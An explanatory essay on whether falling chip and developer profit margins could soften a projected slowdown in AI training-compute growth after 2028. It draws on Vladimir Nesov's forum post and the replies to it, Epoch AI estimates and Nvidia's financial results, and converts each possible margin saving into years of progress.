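# Could collapsing profit margins and falling investment explain a large slowdown in AI training compute?

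## What sets training compute, and what separates a drop from slower growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The leading models of 2024 took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute has grown about 4.4x a year since 2010, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Most of that growth came from increased spending, and better hardware contributed less.

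If training compute grows because budgets are rising, that growth may slow when budgets stop rising. In a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) projected that the compute behind frontier models (the most capable of their time) would go from growing 3.55x a year to 1.4x a year once funding levels off. A reader objected that chip industry profit margins would collapse in such a slump, making compute cheaper and softening the slowdown, though perhaps only once. Simple arithmetic shows that whether a change happens once or repeats every year matters more than its size.

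### Training compute as a product

A frontier model trains on a training system: chips, networking, buildings and power working together on one job. Its training compute is a product of four terms:

C = M × P × T × U

M is the money spent on the training system. P is price-performance, the computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. T is the running time, and U is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves.

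Training compute is the product of spending on the system, peak speed per dollar, training time and utilisation, so doubling any one of them doubles compute. In Nesov's figures for a typical system of 2024, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, cost $4–5 billion including the surrounding infrastructure. At $4.5 billion, a dollar buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Running the system for three and a half months at 40% utilisation gives about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, near Nesov's rounder figure of 3 × 10²⁶.

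M covers the system for one model, which is less than a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final training run comes after a long process of running experiments, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. A developer short of money could therefore protect the final run for a while by cutting this earlier work.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln C = ln M + ln P + ln T + ln U, so the logarithmic growth rates of the four terms add up to that of compute, and each term's share can be calculated. Epoch AI estimated growth rates for a slightly different split, using frontier models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. The logarithms are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, so these factors account for roughly 27%, 40% and 33% of their combined growth. Utilisation may have added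 another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable data. The three main factors multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data.

The speed of the whole system can be written as the number of chips times the speed per chip, or as M × P. The second version, in dollars, is more useful here because it includes the price of a chip, which includes the chip designer's profit.

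### Drops and slowdowns

After a one-time drop in the level of compute, growth resumes at its earlier rate, whereas in a lasting slowdown the yearly growth rate falls. On a logarithmic chart, where steady growth is a straight line, a drop shifts the line down without changing its slope. A slowdown makes the line less steep, so the gap to the old trend keeps widening.

Economists make the same distinction for whole economies. Robert Lucas called the two "level effects" and "growth effects" in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988). In the standard growth model he reviewed, a country that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but it doesn't grow faster in the long run.

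A drop costs time, and how much depends on the growth that follows. Suppose compute falls by a factor D (2 for a halving) and then grows by a factor g each year. It regains its old level after t years, when gᵗ = D, so

time lost = ln D / ln g

When compute grows 3.55x a year, halving it causes a delay of 0.69 / 1.27, or a little over half a year. When compute grows 1.4x a year, the delay is 0.69 / 0.34, or about two years. A fall to one tenth causes a delay of 1.8 years at the faster rate and almost seven at the slower one. Every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. The formula also applies to sudden increases, so with 1.4x annual growth, a one-time doubling of compute brings every later milestone forward by about two years.

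Unlike a one-time drop, slower growth puts compute further below its old trend every year. If growth slows from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, compute falls below that trend by a factor of 2.5 after one year, 16 after three and about 100 after five. The gap reaches a factor of two, the same as after a one-time halving, in less than nine months. At the slower rate, growth that used to take one year takes almost four.

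In practice, a one-time change in level can look like a change in growth rate for a while. Lucas noted that level effects can take years to play out, so a reform that recovers 5% of output over ten years adds about half a percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. If chip prices fell gradually over five years until a budget bought twice as much compute, growth of 1.4x a year would show up as 1.6x for those five years and then return to 1.4x. Someone looking at the third year's data could easily mistake this for a new trend, and telling the difference takes a longer record and some statistics.

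### Why a ratio runs out

Several quantities in this debate are ratios that cannot exceed 1, such as a profit margin, a developer's share of the world's chips, and AI's share of GDP. We can write compute as x × R, where x is one of these ratios and R is everything else. If x is x₀ today, raising it can multiply compute by at most 1/x₀. Over t years, that adds at most ln(1/x₀)/t a year to average growth, a limit that shrinks towards zero as t increases. A rising ratio therefore lifts the level of compute, and raises growth while it is rising, but it cannot sustain growth for ever.

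The largest developers' share of the world's computing capacity can grow only so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. A reader of Nesov's post had already made a similar point. The reader calculated training compute as chip efficiency times world chip production times the share of chips in the training run times running time, and remarked that growth in the share "goes to 1x by definition", meaning the share stops growing.

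A single training run has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) put one frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity, so that share could rise at most fortyfold. If training compute grows 4–5x a year and capacity grows 2.3x, a single run would use all installed capacity in roughly five to seven years, or later if part of the growth comes from longer runs.

Running time and utilisation have limits too. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. The limit on running time is economic. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 if the trend held. *AI in 2030* cites reports that run lengths have already levelled off at about two months. Longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018, and on either account that source of growth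 is ending or has ended. Compute growth would then slow even if profits and investment held up, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

Over the long run, training compute depends on money and price-performance, and the money available has a limit, though a high and moving one. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. Five more doublings would bring it to 96%. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) extrapolates the capital received by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was growing 2.2x to 3.5x a year. On that trend, the three would have taken in the equivalent of over 60% of US venture capital by mid-2027, and more than all the wealth now in the world by mid-2033. The paper does not predict whether growth would continue at a slower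 exponential rate or collapse when the capital runs out.

These limits need not bind soon, since temporary sources drove most US growth for two generations. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) attributes only around 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the only permanent source in its model. Nearly all the rest came from rising education, a better allocation of workers and a growing share of people in research, none of which can keep rising indefinitely. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones 2014) had attributed more than three quarters of growth to education and research alone.

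The argument is also weaker for decreases. A ratio cannot rise above 1, but it can keep halving towards zero, and a training budget that halved every year would keep pulling compute down for as long as the halving continued. A margin collapse therefore counts as a one-time drop only if the margin eventually stabilizes.

### When lower spending slows progress itself

The analysis so far assumes that R grows at a pace independent of spending. This may be wrong, and if the level of spending does affect R's growth, that is the main exception to the separation of level and growth. Another reader of Nesov's post argued that better chips require ever more research, which chip designers fund from sales, so flat sales would bring gains in hardware efficiency close to zero. Nesov agreed that a stall in price-performance would deepen the slowdown, but doubted that recent chip progress had depended so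 closely on spending.

Jones's figures support the reader on the direction of the effect but suggest that it is smaller. The number of transistors on a chip grew a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2010, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. In Jones's model, the growth rate is proportional to research effort and declines as the technology advances, though quite slowly for chips (β ≈ 0.2 in his notation). If research had stayed flat, growth would have eased from 35% a year to about 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty, so "close to zero" looks too strong for the first couple of decades. An outright cut would act faster, because in the simplest version of the model halving research effort immediately halves the growth rate. A fall in spending that begins as a drop can therefore lead to slower growth.

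### Two margins with opposite effects

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what was sold. Two gross margins matter for training compute, and mixing them up leads to the opposite conclusion.

The chip margin is the profit margin of a chip designer such as Nvidia, and it affects P. The price of a chip is its cost divided by one minus the margin. A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $20,000 at a margin of 50% and for $12,500 at 20%, so the same money buys 1.6 times as many chips. The most it can buy is twice as many, at a margin of zero. The gain is smaller for a whole training system, because buildings, cooling and much else stay the same price. Nesov was asked whether developers could build their systems for less, and replied that cheaper chips would mean more compute for the same money. The budget depends on what investors will pay, and cheaper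 chips give them no reason to pay less.

The developer margin is the margin of a company that builds and sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it affects training compute through M. A developer with $10 billion of revenue and a 60% margin has $6 billion for research, training and all other expenses. At 30%, it has $3 billion. If revenue keeps growing as before, the fall in margin causes a one-time drop in this money rather than slower growth.

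Outside money can fill the gap, at least for a time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, part of a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But lenders advance such sums against the developer's future payments, so their lending still depends on the margin they expect the developer to earn.

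A slump could lower the profit margins of both AI developers and chip designers. The two margins are partly linked directly, because the price or rent that developers pay for chips includes the chip designers' margin. If a developer's budget halved and the price of a complete training system also halved, training compute would not change.

### A cut in investment and an end to its growth

Over several years, flat spending reduces training compute more than a single cut followed by renewed growth. Suppose spending on training systems halves in a bad year and then grows as fast as it did before. Compute halves too, and at 3.55x a year the industry loses about half a year. If spending instead stays flat, M stops contributing to growth. Once running time and utilisation have also levelled off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, or 1.4x a year in Nesov's projection. The loss is large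 because much of the growth in compute comes from rising spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in total compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

The compute stock, meaning all the capacity installed at a given time, changes more gradually than chip sales. By Epoch AI's count, chip sales measured in computing power have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales levelled off now and no old chips retired, the stock would still grow by about 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. A developer that can use older chips as well as new ones would therefore feel the slowdown gradually.

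| Event | Effect on the level of training compute | Effect on its yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip margin falls and settles | One-time rise | None after prices settle |
| Developer margin falls and settles | One-time drop, unless outside money fills the gap | None if revenue grows as before |
| Investment halves, then grows as before | Halves; about half a year lost at 3.55x growth | None after the cut |
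| Investment stops growing | No immediate drop | Falls towards the growth of price-performance |
| A developer's share of the world's chips reaches its ceiling | No immediate drop | Its total compute grows only as fast as the world's |
| Lower chip sales shrink chip research | Little at first | Price-performance improves more slowly |

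## The 2025 projection of a slowdown after 2028, and the dispute over margins

In May 2025, when two generations of large training systems were running and a third was under construction, Nesov used the three to estimate how fast computing speed and cost were rising. He extended both trends until the cost looked unaffordable, then asked how fast compute would grow if spending stopped rising.

### Three systems and two growth rates

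The first system in *Slowdown After 2028* is the one OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Other estimates of the number of chips ranged from 20,000 to 25,000. The second is the 2024 generation, with 100,000 H100 chips. The third is a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI. It was due to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Nesov assumed that each system trains a model for three and a half months at 40% utilisation, so none of the growth comes from longer training runs or higher utilisation.

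| Year | Chips | Peak speed (operations a second) | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | Not given | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Peak speed rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026. The fourth root of 160 is 3.55, which gives growth of 3.55x a year.

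The cost trend is based on only the last two systems. Including its share of everything around it, an H100 cost about $45,000 and a Blackwell chip about $55,000, but the Blackwell chip was 2.5 times as fast. Speed per dollar therefore about doubled in two years. That is 1.42x a year, close to the long-run trend of 1.39x that Nesov took from Epoch AI. Over the same two years, the cost of a leading system rose from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion, or 2.35x a year. Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, slightly less than 3.55, because speed grew faster from 2022 to 2024 than in the two years covered by the cost figures.

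If its cost grew 2.35x a year, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the first "borderline plausible" and thought the second probably could not happen unless AI became much more capable. His later estimate that the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year in capital spending helps explain this judgment. A training system can use two years of that spending, because Nvidia releases major new hardware about every two years. The resulting $160 billion would cover the 2028 system but fall far short of the cost of the 2030 one.

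The cost trend is weak because it rests on only two data points. Pairing the highest 2024 cost with the lowest 2026 cost gives growth of 2.1x a year and a 2030 system that costs about $430 billion. The opposite pairing gives 2.65x a year and about $1.4 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than twice what a company spending $80 billion a year could pay, so the uncertainty in the trend hardly changes when costs would exceed the budget, and a larger budget would change that date more.

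### What "3.7x slower" means

Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4x a year. Nesov described this as 3.7x slower than growth of 3.55x a year. His figure is the ratio of the logarithms of the two rates, ln 3.55 (about 1.27) divided by ln 1.4 (about 0.34). Dividing 3.55 by 1.4 instead gives about 2.5, and dividing the yearly increases, 255% and 40%, gives more than 6.

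The comparison should use logarithms because they determine how long a given amount of scaling takes. On the faster trend, compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22 years, until 2050.

The 2050 date depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves, because small differences in the rate compound over decades. The second increase would take 29 years if price-performance improved 1.3x a year, and 19 years if it improved 1.5x a year.

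### The condition

The projection holds only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. If it has, investors may pay for the larger systems, and the slowdown might not happen.

In 2025, developers had recently begun to improve their models with reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nesov saw no public evidence that this kept working as developers put much more compute into it. In projecting years of slow growth up to 2050, he also assumed that it doesn't keep working and that nothing else transformative turns up. He did not particularly expect this scenario but could not confidently rule it out.

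One commenter on the post used today's technology giants to estimate how large a transformative success would have to be. By this estimate, a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in something like $100 billion a year, too little to pay for trillion-dollar systems. AI that could do a good part of human work would compete for some of the tens of trillions of dollars spent on labour worldwide. Another commenter thought market size too speculative to guide a forecast. They preferred forecasts of revenue, which people could check each year, because investors can see what the last system earned before they pay for the next one. Forecasting revenue seems more useful, since it bases the date of a slowdown on figures that companies report well before 2029.

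### Counting chips instead of dollars

The reader who brought up chip margins posts under the name romeo and helped to write AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. This reader's calculation starts from the supply of chips and leaves out money altogether:

C = speed per mm² of chip × mm² of chips made worldwide × share of those chips in the run × running time

The first two growth rates match AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that chip efficiency would improve 1.35x a year and AI chip production would grow 1.65x a year, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25x a year. romeo added 1.5x annual growth in the share of chips that one training run uses. Multiplied together, these rates give training compute growth of about 3.4x a year for the next few years, so the two methods give nearly the same growth rate for the fast period.

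They disagree about what happens next. In this account, production could grow quickly at first because AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. AI chips could take over spare capacity as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging (which joins chips and memory into one unit). Once that capacity ran out, growth would depend on building new factories, and romeo expected it to slow to about 1.3x a year. The share of chips used in a single training run would also stop rising. With chip efficiency improving 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56x a year, a slowdown of 2.8x on the logarithmic measure.

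The supply-side method gives Nesov's 1.4x only with more pessimistic inputs. Even if production grew only 1.2x a year, chip efficiency could improve by only 1.16x a year, about half its recent pace on a log scale. romeo expected some slowing but would not bet on that much.

Over 22 years, the difference between growth of 1.4x and 1.56x a year compounds to a factor of about 11. At the higher rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

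Nesov doubted that we can infer much about a single training system from the supply of chips. He thought the number of chips a company has is unrelated to the world total, at least while the company's share is far from 0% or 100%. In his view, cost limits a single system, and he didn't expect cheaper silicon to ease that limit, because wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) are getting more complicated to make. His objection was fair in 2025 but has weakened since, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. If the largest developers keep growing faster than the industry, total chip production will limit how much they can buy within a few years.

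### What the margins were meant to explain

romeo suggested that the two methods gave different answers because Nesov's calculation kept profit margins fixed, although chip designers should have to accept lower margins when investment stops growing.

Both forecasts already contain a large slowdown, in one because spending stops growing and in the other because of limits on factories and on the share of chips. Falling chip margins make compute cheaper, so they cannot cause the slowdown. They came up in the discussion as a possible reason compute might grow 1.56x a year instead of 1.4x.

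Falling margins also don't easily explain the difference between the forecasts. For a flat budget to buy 1.56 times as much compute each year, price-performance would have to improve about 11% a year faster than Nesov assumed. Nesov put the avoidable margin at no more than about 60% of a system's cost, so removing all of it would multiply compute by 2.5 at most. That gain would cover the extra 11% a year for only eight and a half of the 22 years in dispute.

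Eliminating the entire chip margin would make up for only the first year of the slowdown, when compute falls 2.5x below its old trend.

romeo saw this difficulty at once, writing that the collapse "should be a one time fall (albeit a big one)" and so did not fully account for the gap. The same comment conceded that Nesov might be closer to the truth after 2035, when 1.3x growth in chip production could prove too optimistic.

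Timing also matters, because a margin collapse would soften the slowdown only if most of it came after funding had leveled off. If chips got cheaper before then, the extra compute would arrive while compute was still growing fast. The systems of 2028 or 2029 would be larger than Nesov projected, and growth after them would look even slower by comparison.

Nesov was also wary of adding any single "one-time" gain to a long-run trend. He suspected that the steady improvement in price-performance is largely made up of such gains, and that different people notice different ones at different times. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds the next visible gain may count it twice. This argument is strongest over decades, but in the few years after a slump, an unusually large fall in margins could still push price-performance above its trend.

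In a later comment, romeo in effect accepted the point and counted the falling margin as part of the trend. Speed per unit of chip area would improve about 1.25x a year until 2045, and manufacturing would get about 5% cheaper each year. A gradual fall in Nvidia's margin would add a fourfold gain over the period, or about 7% a year. Together these come to roughly 1.4x a year, the rate Nesov had assumed from the start. Without the falling margin, the rate would be about 1.3x. In this version, the falling margin only keeps compute on Nesov's path instead of lifting it above that path.

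### Where the two forecasts met

When pressed, romeo said that margins were not the only explanation. Prices throughout the supply chain could matter too, including equipment costs and engineers' salaries. The supply-side figures might also be too high. Growth of 1.2x in both production and efficiency would be plausible, and together these give 1.44x, almost Nesov's number. Finally, romeo suggested that Nesov's assumption of flat investment might be too low, since budgets could at least grow with the economy.

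Nesov took up this last suggestion, using an earlier investment boom as a guide. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble, at the telecom companies Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could spend three to four times as much every year. He assumed that the leading AI companies of 2050 would spend three times $140 billion a year, or $420 billion. Two years of that spending would pay for an $840 billion training system, six times the cost of the 2028 one. A sixfold increase equals about five years of growth at 1.4x a year, so he moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

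A sixfold rise over 22 years is a little under 1.1x a year. romeo replied that this fitted the supply-side estimate and proposed a joint figure of about 1.55x a year for 2028 to 2045, a slowdown of roughly 3x.

| Forecast for the years after 2028 | Yearly growth of its parts | Yearly growth of compute | Slowdown, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, May 2025 | Spending 1.0x, price-performance 1.4x | 1.4x | 3.7x |
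| romeo, first reply | Chip production 1.3x, chip efficiency 1.2x | 1.56x | 2.8x |
| Joint figure, 2028–2045 | Spending 1.1x, price-performance 1.4x | About 1.55x | About 3x |

The gap closed because the spending term changed. Price-performance stayed at 1.4x, so the agreement includes no extra gain from a margin collapse, even though the dispute began over margins. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be, because each side could see the other's numbers and Nesov's 1.1x rests on one historical comparison.

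Nesov expected spending to fall and then grow faster from a lower level, rather than rise smoothly by 1.1x a year. He expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", with many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant. Suppose spending on the leading system halved between 2028 and 2032 and then climbed to $840 billion by 2050. If price-performance improved 1.4x a year, compute would grow about 1.2x a year during the bust and 1.6x a year afterwards. Growth would still average about 1.5x a year over the whole period, but the slowdown would look much deeper in 2032 than the joint figure suggests, and milder in 2040.

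In the same discussion, he made two smaller concessions. He conceded that adoption alone would keep AI companies growing for years, even without better models, and that training runs would get longer than three and a half months once training systems grow more slowly and training methods settle. Runs of nine months, the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, would multiply compute by about 2.6. This is another gain that developers can make only once, and it is about as large as the largest possible gain from falling chip margins.

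### Nesov's later revisions

Nesov first revised his estimate of costs. He had left out most of the expense of buildings, power and cooling, assuming that they outlast several generations of chips. But new systems need so much power and cooling in each rack that older sites are of little use, so companies have to pay for new sites and new chips at the same time. At Abilene this added about $15 billion to some $27 billion of computing hardware. He concluded that a limited budget would buy about 30% less compute until 2030. He expected the shortfall to disappear by about 2035, as companies became able to put new chips into existing buildings, and he left his long-run projection unchanged.

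Around the end of 2025 he also changed his estimate of when the fast period would end. To stay on trend, a training system in 2028 would need about five gigawatts of power, and he now expected only two. He expected developers to reach the size projected for 2028 around 2030, and funding to mostly level off between 2029 and 2031.

In the same comments, he expected that without a crash, the best models of 2031 would have 200–400 times the training compute of those in use when he wrote. A crash might make this up to 3x lower. He thought the damage would be limited because a leading company would need only two to four gigawatts for training by 2030, and as much again for serving customers. Revenue of $40–80 billion a year could pay for that, and a strong survivor such as Google could take over the failed companies' half-built sites and hire their researchers.

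A 3x shortfall is a one-time drop, provided that growth then recovers. It would delay training compute by two and a half years if growth is 1.55x a year, or by a little over three years if growth is 1.4x. Nesov offered the 3x figure as a rough judgement, without a calculation, and it depends on at least one large company coming through the crash in good financial shape.

By mid-2026 he had projected compute year by year for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The largest models of 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, those of 2028 about 2 × 10²⁸ and those of 2031 about 2.2 × 10²⁹. Compute would grow 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year for the next three years, a more gradual slowdown than the sudden change to 1.4x in the original post.

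The 2028 figure is less than half the 5 × 10²⁸ that he projected in 2025. The real reduction is larger, because the new path assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process at least twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the original calculation. Part of the difference arises because the new path assumes that a system of Abilene's size trains the models of 2027, a year later than in the original.

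### How the funding assumptions have fared

Spending has shown no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year and planned similar growth for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. OpenAI's spending covers far more than one training system, but it is growing faster than the 2.35x a year that Nesov assumed for a system's cost.

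The $140 billion system now seems more plausible, because AI capital spending is near $1 trillion a year and the system would take about a seventh of one year's total. The $770 billion system would take more than three quarters, so Nesov's distinction between plausible and implausible systems still roughly holds. Cloud companies' spending is growing more slowly than 2.35x a year, so the leading systems can stay on trend only by taking a larger share of the total.

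The scenario's central condition is now less certain to hold. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to a reported $45 billion in May, so one company was nearly halfway to the $100 billion that the reply under Nesov's post associated with a merely useful product. Nesov has also changed his view of reasoning training. He once doubted that it did more than draw out what models could already do, and he now describes it as the only way they learn deep skills. Neither fact shows that investors will pay for a $770 billion system, but together they make a plateau in 2029 less likely than it looked when he wrote.

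Epoch AI similarly argued, though for a different reason, that growth of 4x a year would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's AI compute, sustaining that rate would require capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI still did not expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because the compute stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

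The world's supply of AI compute has also grown faster than the 2.25x a year that AI 2027 projected. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Forecasters who worry about supply now expect a slowdown in the early 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 work, puts current growth at around 2.2x a year and projects a fall to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast gives its totals in gigawatts, so these rates may leave out improvements in speed per watt.

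Chip margins are more likely to fall in a slowdown caused by a lack of money than in one caused by a shortage, because chip designers cut prices when buyers hold back but have little reason to when buyers are competing for every chip. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips has risen by about 30% in 2026. If limited supply ends the period of fast growth before a lack of funding does, chip margins could stay high, which would delay even the one-time gain from cheaper compute.

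## Nvidia's margin: how much cheaper compute could get, once

How far compute prices could fall in a slump depends on how much of a chip's price is profit. About three quarters of revenue at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is gross profit, so giving up all of that profit would cut its chip prices to about a quarter. The price of a whole training system could fall much less, because more than half of the money goes to other things.

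### What Nvidia earns on a chip

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8%. It therefore spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold. It spent another $9.2 billion on research and other operating expenses, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Nvidia's gross margin has stayed high despite this growth. Excluding stock-based pay, it was 75.5% in the year to January 2025 and 71.3% the following year, when revenue rose 65%.

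An outside estimate for a single chip also suggests a high margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, at about 80%, which implies a price of roughly $32,000. Memory is the largest cost at $2,900, followed by advanced packaging at $1,100. The silicon that does the calculating makes up less than 15% of the production cost. The estimate covers the chip module but not the server or rack, and it is based partly on analysts' figures and teardowns because many of the real prices are secret.

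Nvidia could not give up its whole gross margin for long, because that money also pays for research on its next chips. If it had cut prices until its operating profit was zero, it would have sold the same goods for $38 billion instead of $116 billion. Buyers would have gotten three times as much for their money, and Nvidia would still have had a gross margin of 24%. With no gross margin, buyers would have gotten four times as much.

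A partial collapse in Nvidia's margin would give buyers much of the benefit of a full one, because price equals cost divided by one minus the margin. A drop in the margin from 75% to 50% halves the price. A drop from 50% to 25% lowers it by a third, and a drop from 25% to zero lowers it by a quarter.

### Why the margin would fall

Nvidia can charge so much because buyers want more chips than the industry can make. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). While every chip designer can sell all its chips, none gains by undercutting the others. Once supply catches up, a designer with unsold chips can win orders by cutting prices, and its rivals have to follow or lose sales. Prices then move towards the cost of making another chip plus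 enough to pay for research.

Whether Nvidia's margin falls depends on competition, because flat spending alone would not give Nvidia a reason to cut prices. Suppose Nvidia is the only seller of AI chips and buyers will spend exactly $100 billion on them. At $32,000 a chip, it sells 3.1 million chips, which cost $20 billion to make. If it halves the price, it sells 6.25 million chips for the same $100 billion, but they cost $40 billion to make, so its profit falls by $20 billion.

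So romeo's argument that margins should collapse once investment stops growing also depends on rivals having chips to spare. Such rivals exist, but they have not yet forced Nvidia to lower its margins. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from the cloud companies' own chips, and Kress largely avoided the question. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% in its next fiscal year, which suggests that a price war is unlikely before 2028.

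### From a chip to a training system

The saving on a whole system is the share of its cost that goes to Nvidia, multiplied by the fraction by which Nvidia's price falls. The forum estimates differ mainly because they use different values for these two numbers.

The upper bound of about 60% in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* comes from a worked example of a system with 100,000 H100 chips. The costs per chip are:

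- $33,800 for the server
- $8,200 for networking within each block of 1,024 chips
- $2,000 to connect the blocks
- $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling, power and construction

The total is $49,000. If 90% of the server's price is margin, removing it saves $30,400, or 62% of the total. The same budget then buys 2.6 times as much compute.

A 90% margin is plausible for the chip alone. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the H100's gross margin at more than 85%. But the price of a server also covers ordinary processors, memory, a case and assembly, so treating 90% of it as avoidable profit is generous. The $5,000 for the site is also low, at a tenth of the total. In Nesov's later figures for the Abilene data centre, the site accounts for more than a third.

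A later reply to romeo put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a data centre's cost. It used figures from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) for a one-gigawatt data centre. Nvidia's chips and related parts cost $22 billion, all the computing equipment $34 billion, and the complete site about $50 billion.

Nvidia's reported results suggest that 25% is too low an estimate of the saving from removing its whole margin. Nvidia accounts for 44% of the data centre's cost. At a gross margin of 74.8%, its gross profit would be $16.5 billion, or 33% of the total cost, and its operating profit would be $14.7 billion, or 29%. A 25% saving would leave Nvidia with a gross margin of about 42%, so the figure works better as an estimate of a partial collapse. This fits the remark in the reply that the margin would not fall all the way to zero.

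Even 33% may be somewhat low, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment, and some of its profit may be in the other $12 billion of computing equipment. If Nvidia sold all $34 billion of computing equipment at the same margin, its gross profit would be 51% of the total cost. Another commenter on Nesov's post estimated that removing most of Nvidia's margin would save 30–60%, depending on how much of the cost is chips. At today's costs, the saving would probably be near the bottom of that range.

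romeo's fourfold gain is what buyers of the chips alone would get if a 75% margin fell to zero. It cannot apply to a whole system with these costs. If Nvidia gave away its $22 billion of equipment, the remaining $28 billion would still have to be paid, and a fixed budget would buy only 1.8 times as much compute.

The table converts each saving into years of progress at 1.4x a year, the rate at which Nesov expected compute to grow once spending levels off. The last column shows average growth if the gain is spread evenly over 20 years.

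| Estimate | Cost saved | Compute per dollar | Years of progress saved | Yearly growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later forum reply | 25% | 1.33x | 0.9 | 1.42x |
| Nvidia's operating profit removed | 29% | 1.42x | 1.0 | 1.42x |
| Nvidia's gross profit removed | 33% | 1.49x | 1.2 | 1.43x |
| Upper bound for an H100 system | 62% | 2.6x | 2.9 | 1.47x |
| romeo's fourfold gain | 75% | 4x | 4.1 | 1.50x |

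At current costs, eliminating Nvidia's entire gross margin would bring Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase in compute forward by a little over a year, from 2050 to 2049.

### A single gain spread over twenty years

If Nvidia's gross profit disappeared gradually over 20 years, the same gain could look like a slightly faster trend, with price-performance improving by an extra 2% a year. A fixed budget would buy 1.43x as much compute each year as the year before, instead of 1.40x. After 20 years it would buy 1.49x as much as it would have if margins had not fallen, and growth would then return to 1.40x a year.

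If the margin disappeared in three years instead, growth would be 1.6x a year while it fell, and compute would still be at the same level by the twentieth year as in the slow decline. The fast decline would be easy to see in the data, but a forecaster watching part of the slow one would probably not notice the extra 2%.

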